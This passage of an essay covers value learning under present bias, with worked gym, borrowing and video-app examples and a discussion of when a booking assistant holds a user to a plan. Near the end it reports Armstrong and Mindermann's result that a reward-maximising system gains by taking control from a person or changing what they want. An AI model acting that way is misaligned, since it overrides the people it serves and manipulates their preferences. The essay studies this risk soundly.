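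*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes this kind of fitting as a projection, in which the learner finds the closest match among the behaviours its parameters can express. The framework allows for other parameters, such as one for biased beliefs. A designer could add one for how often a person keeps to an earlier plan, but would then need to know when people made their plans.

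### Several types at once

A learner that keeps probabilities over types can correct itself. In the section on inferring goals, with α = 3, one dropped gym plan raised the probability that the person was naive from 33% to 66%. If the same person joins and drops out again with the same rewards, that probability rises to 93%. The probability that the benefit outweighs the fee and effort rises from 74% to 97%.

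That confidence depends on which explanations the learner considers. Suppose the designer adds a fourth type, who acts for reasons the learner cannot see and is equally likely to choose either option at each decision. If all four types start out equally likely, naivety is only 46% probable after two dropped plans. The lower figure seems more reasonable, because a parent whose childcare fell through twice would leave the same record as a naive person.

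The learner should also keep separate probabilities for separate activities, since experienced payday borrowers predicted their behaviour far better than gym members did. This leaves it with less data about each activity, so it could start from what similar people do and adjust as it learns more about the person.

People may also change while the learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that a learner can work out differences in value by counting how often a person picks each option, if the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule and their estimates of the rewards improve over time. At α = 1, a member who exercises on 27% of visits and goes home on 73% must value exercising at 1 less than going home.

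However, the paper assumes that people do not discount. The figure of −1 is correct for the gym member at the door, but a learner that made this assumption would conclude that the benefit is 15 when it is 30. Counting more visits would make it more certain of this mistake. A better learner would have to allow for people who are still finding out what they like or how present-biased they are.

### Learning the bias from data

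Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into actions, then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. They tested this on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids, using 8,000 demonstrations for each kind.

One version first used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how the demonstrator planned. The other had no known rewards, but started from a network that imitated a perfect planner. The table shows the reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that a perfect planner would earn for the demonstrator by following the inferred rewards. All four methods used the same kind of network.

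| Demonstrator | Assumes perfect choices | Assumes noisy choices | Learns from known rewards | Learns from a near-perfect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| Naive, with choice noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Sophisticated, with choice noise | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 77.0% |

Known rewards helped a great deal when choices were noisy. Without noise, a conventional planning algorithm that ignored the bias did better than any of the networks, scoring 96–97%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helped, but that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit. They suggest that ignoring a bias did little harm in these tasks because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. A gym member's decision to go home is less direct evidence of what the member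 wants.

Better networks could reduce the inaccuracy, but the method would still need outside assumptions. Without known rewards or a near-perfect start, it earned at best about 3% of the maximum. It also assumes that people plan in the same way across tasks, which is doubtful when the tasks are as different as borrowing and exercising.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why a value learner must assume something about how people plan. If a person's way of planning could be anything, any behaviour fits any goal. Someone who joins a gym but goes home instead of exercising may want to exercise and be naive. They may want exactly what they did, including the wasted fee. Or they may hate everything they do and always choose what they want least. All three explanations predict the same actions in every situation,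 so observing the person in more situations cannot show which one is right.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that preferring simpler explanations does not resolve the ambiguity. The explanation that a person wants whatever they do is about as short as an explanation can be, and reversing both a person's goals and their way of pursuing them adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. This result depends on using a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer.

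Despite this objection, a designer can tell the naive, sophisticated and resolute models apart. All three assume that people are trying to get what they want, and under that assumption, forecasts and changes in circumstances can distinguish the models. But the designer cannot infer the assumption itself from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call it normative because it is a view about what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

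### Asking as well as watching

An assistant can ask a gym member how often they would like to go next month and how often they expect to go, then count their visits. Carrera and colleagues use these three measurements to tell naive from sophisticated people. To recognise resolute people, the assistant also needs to see what they do on an occasion they had not planned for.

The answers are still only evidence of what someone wants. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers cannot check inferred rewards against what real people report, because the same biases may affect the reports. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The goal-setting experiments suggest that asking someone for a plan may also help them keep to it. To test this,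 an assistant could ask only in randomly chosen weeks and see whether the person behaves differently in the others.

The best available approach is probably to keep several types open and ask the person questions to decide between them. This needs less data than learning the bias from scratch, and the person's answers can suggest causes the designer left out.

### A platform that infers wants from use

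Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a media platform that aims to make its users better off but sees only how much they use it. Its users, who have both impulsive and deliberate preferences, may spend a long time on the platform and get little out of it. Changes that steadily increase use can eventually make them quit.

This platform would draw very different conclusions about the same person under each of the three models. Suppose someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can open a video app in the evening. The first video is worth 3. Five more follow. Each is worth 4 at the time but causes tiredness worth −6 the next day. When one of these five is about to start, the person values it at 4 − 0.5 × 6 = +1, so they keep watching. Before opening the app, they value each of the five at 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, so they would like to watch only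 the first video.

| Type | What the platform sees | What it might wrongly conclude | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Six videos every evening | The person wants long sessions | A question during the first video about whether to stop after it |
| Sophisticated | The person never opens the app | They do not like the videos | A limit that they can set before they start |
| Resolute | One video every evening | The later videos are not good enough | Nothing |

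The sophisticated person stays away because opening the app is worth 3 − 5 = −2. If only two videos followed the first, opening the app would be worth +1, and they would watch all three. So as the platform adds videos, this person watches more at first and then none at all, like the users who quit in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model.

A naive person sees no need to set a limit before opening the app, because they expect to stop. During the first video they still prefer to stop after it, so the app could offer then to close when it ends. It must make the offer before the next video is about to start, because by then they will want to continue.

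The platform may also change the preferences it is trying to infer. Kanwal and Tran describe a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan over a weekend because of YouTube's recommendations. If the naive person watches eight videos next month, the platform cannot assume that they always wanted to.

### Which preferences to serve

Even a learner that knows a person's rewards, discount function and type must decide which of the person's conflicting preferences to help with. Skalse and Abate note that with non-exponential discounting, there is no longer one clear sense in which a plan is best.

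O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, which removes present bias and, when δ = 1, gives every step equal weight. Joining and exercising is then worth +13. The case for this view is strongest under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where only the self at the door gives today's effort extra weight and all the earlier selves think the visit is worthwhile. The main objection is that this view treats a stronger concern for the present as a mistake without showing that it is one. Under hyperbolic discounting, the person may also never weigh the steps equally.

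A second possibility is to serve the person's initial plan, as a resolute person does. The person did choose this plan, often at a calm moment, and may have arranged other things around it. But the choice of starting point is arbitrary, and an earlier self can be unfair to later ones. Suppose somebody with β = 0.5 borrows money for a pleasure worth 10 today, and repaying it means a loss of 15 later. The plan is worth 10 − 0.5 × 15 = +2.5 when they make it, but 10 − 15 = −5 if every time step counts equally.

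The third candidate is the self who acts, who has to make the effort and knows most about today's circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, are reluctant to overrule any choice. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. They would set aside choices that rest on a demonstrable error, such as misunderstanding the options, but they do not presume a present-biased choice to be an error. Their approach avoids imposing an outsider's view of what is good for someone. But it gives no ranking when a person chooses exercise in advance but chooses to go home at the door, which is when an assistant most needs one.

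Kanwal and Tran would focus on how preferences develop rather than on satisfying a fixed preference. They want AI systems to support preference changes that people endorse on reflection, and to avoid manipulating people. This is a useful limit on what the video platform may do, but it does not settle what the gym member should do tonight.

### When to hold someone to a plan

Suppose an assistant manages the gym member's bookings, and the member asks at the door to cancel the session. The table shows the value of exercising rather than going home in three situations, assuming hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.

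| Situation | Every step equal | Weights when the plan began | Weights at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 16, benefit 30 | +14 | +2 | −1 |
| Effort 16, benefit 20 | +4 | −1.3 | −6 |
| Effort 31 after a sleepless night, benefit 30 | −1 | −5.5 | −16 |

In the first situation, an assistant that serves the long-run view or the initial plan would refuse to cancel, while one that serves the acting self would agree. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not determine what the assistant should do.

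In the second case, the member got the membership and the booking as a gift. Only the long-run view favours exercising, so an assistant that followed it would push the member to do something they wanted neither in advance nor at the door. In the third case, all three views favour cancelling. But an assistant that enforced the wording of the original plan, without asking what the member would have planned had they foreseen a sleepless night, would make an exhausted person exercise.

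The behavioural model affects how the assistant should interpret a request to cancel. A resolute person rarely asks to cancel unless something has changed, so the assistant should usually agree. A naive person may ask even when nothing has changed, but has probably never given the assistant permission to refuse. A sophisticated person may have told the assistant in advance to ignore such requests. That instruction gives the assistant better grounds for refusing than its own estimate of what is good for the person.

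Without a separate limit on its actions, an assistant that is sure of someone's long-run interests could go much further than refusing. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises an irrational person's inferred rewards gains by taking control away from that person. If the system is unsure what the rewards are, it may even gain by changing the person to want something easier to provide. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination.

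One compromise is to let people cancel freely until the day before and, if they agree to this in advance, only for a good reason after that. The member with a benefit of 30 would then decide while exercising still looks worthwhile, but could stay at home after a sleepless night. This arrangement favours the earlier self, but with that self's consent. It also has a drawback that the values in the table don't include. If Bénabou and Tirole are right about how willpower develops, a member whose assistant always holds them to the plan never finds out whether they would have gone without it.
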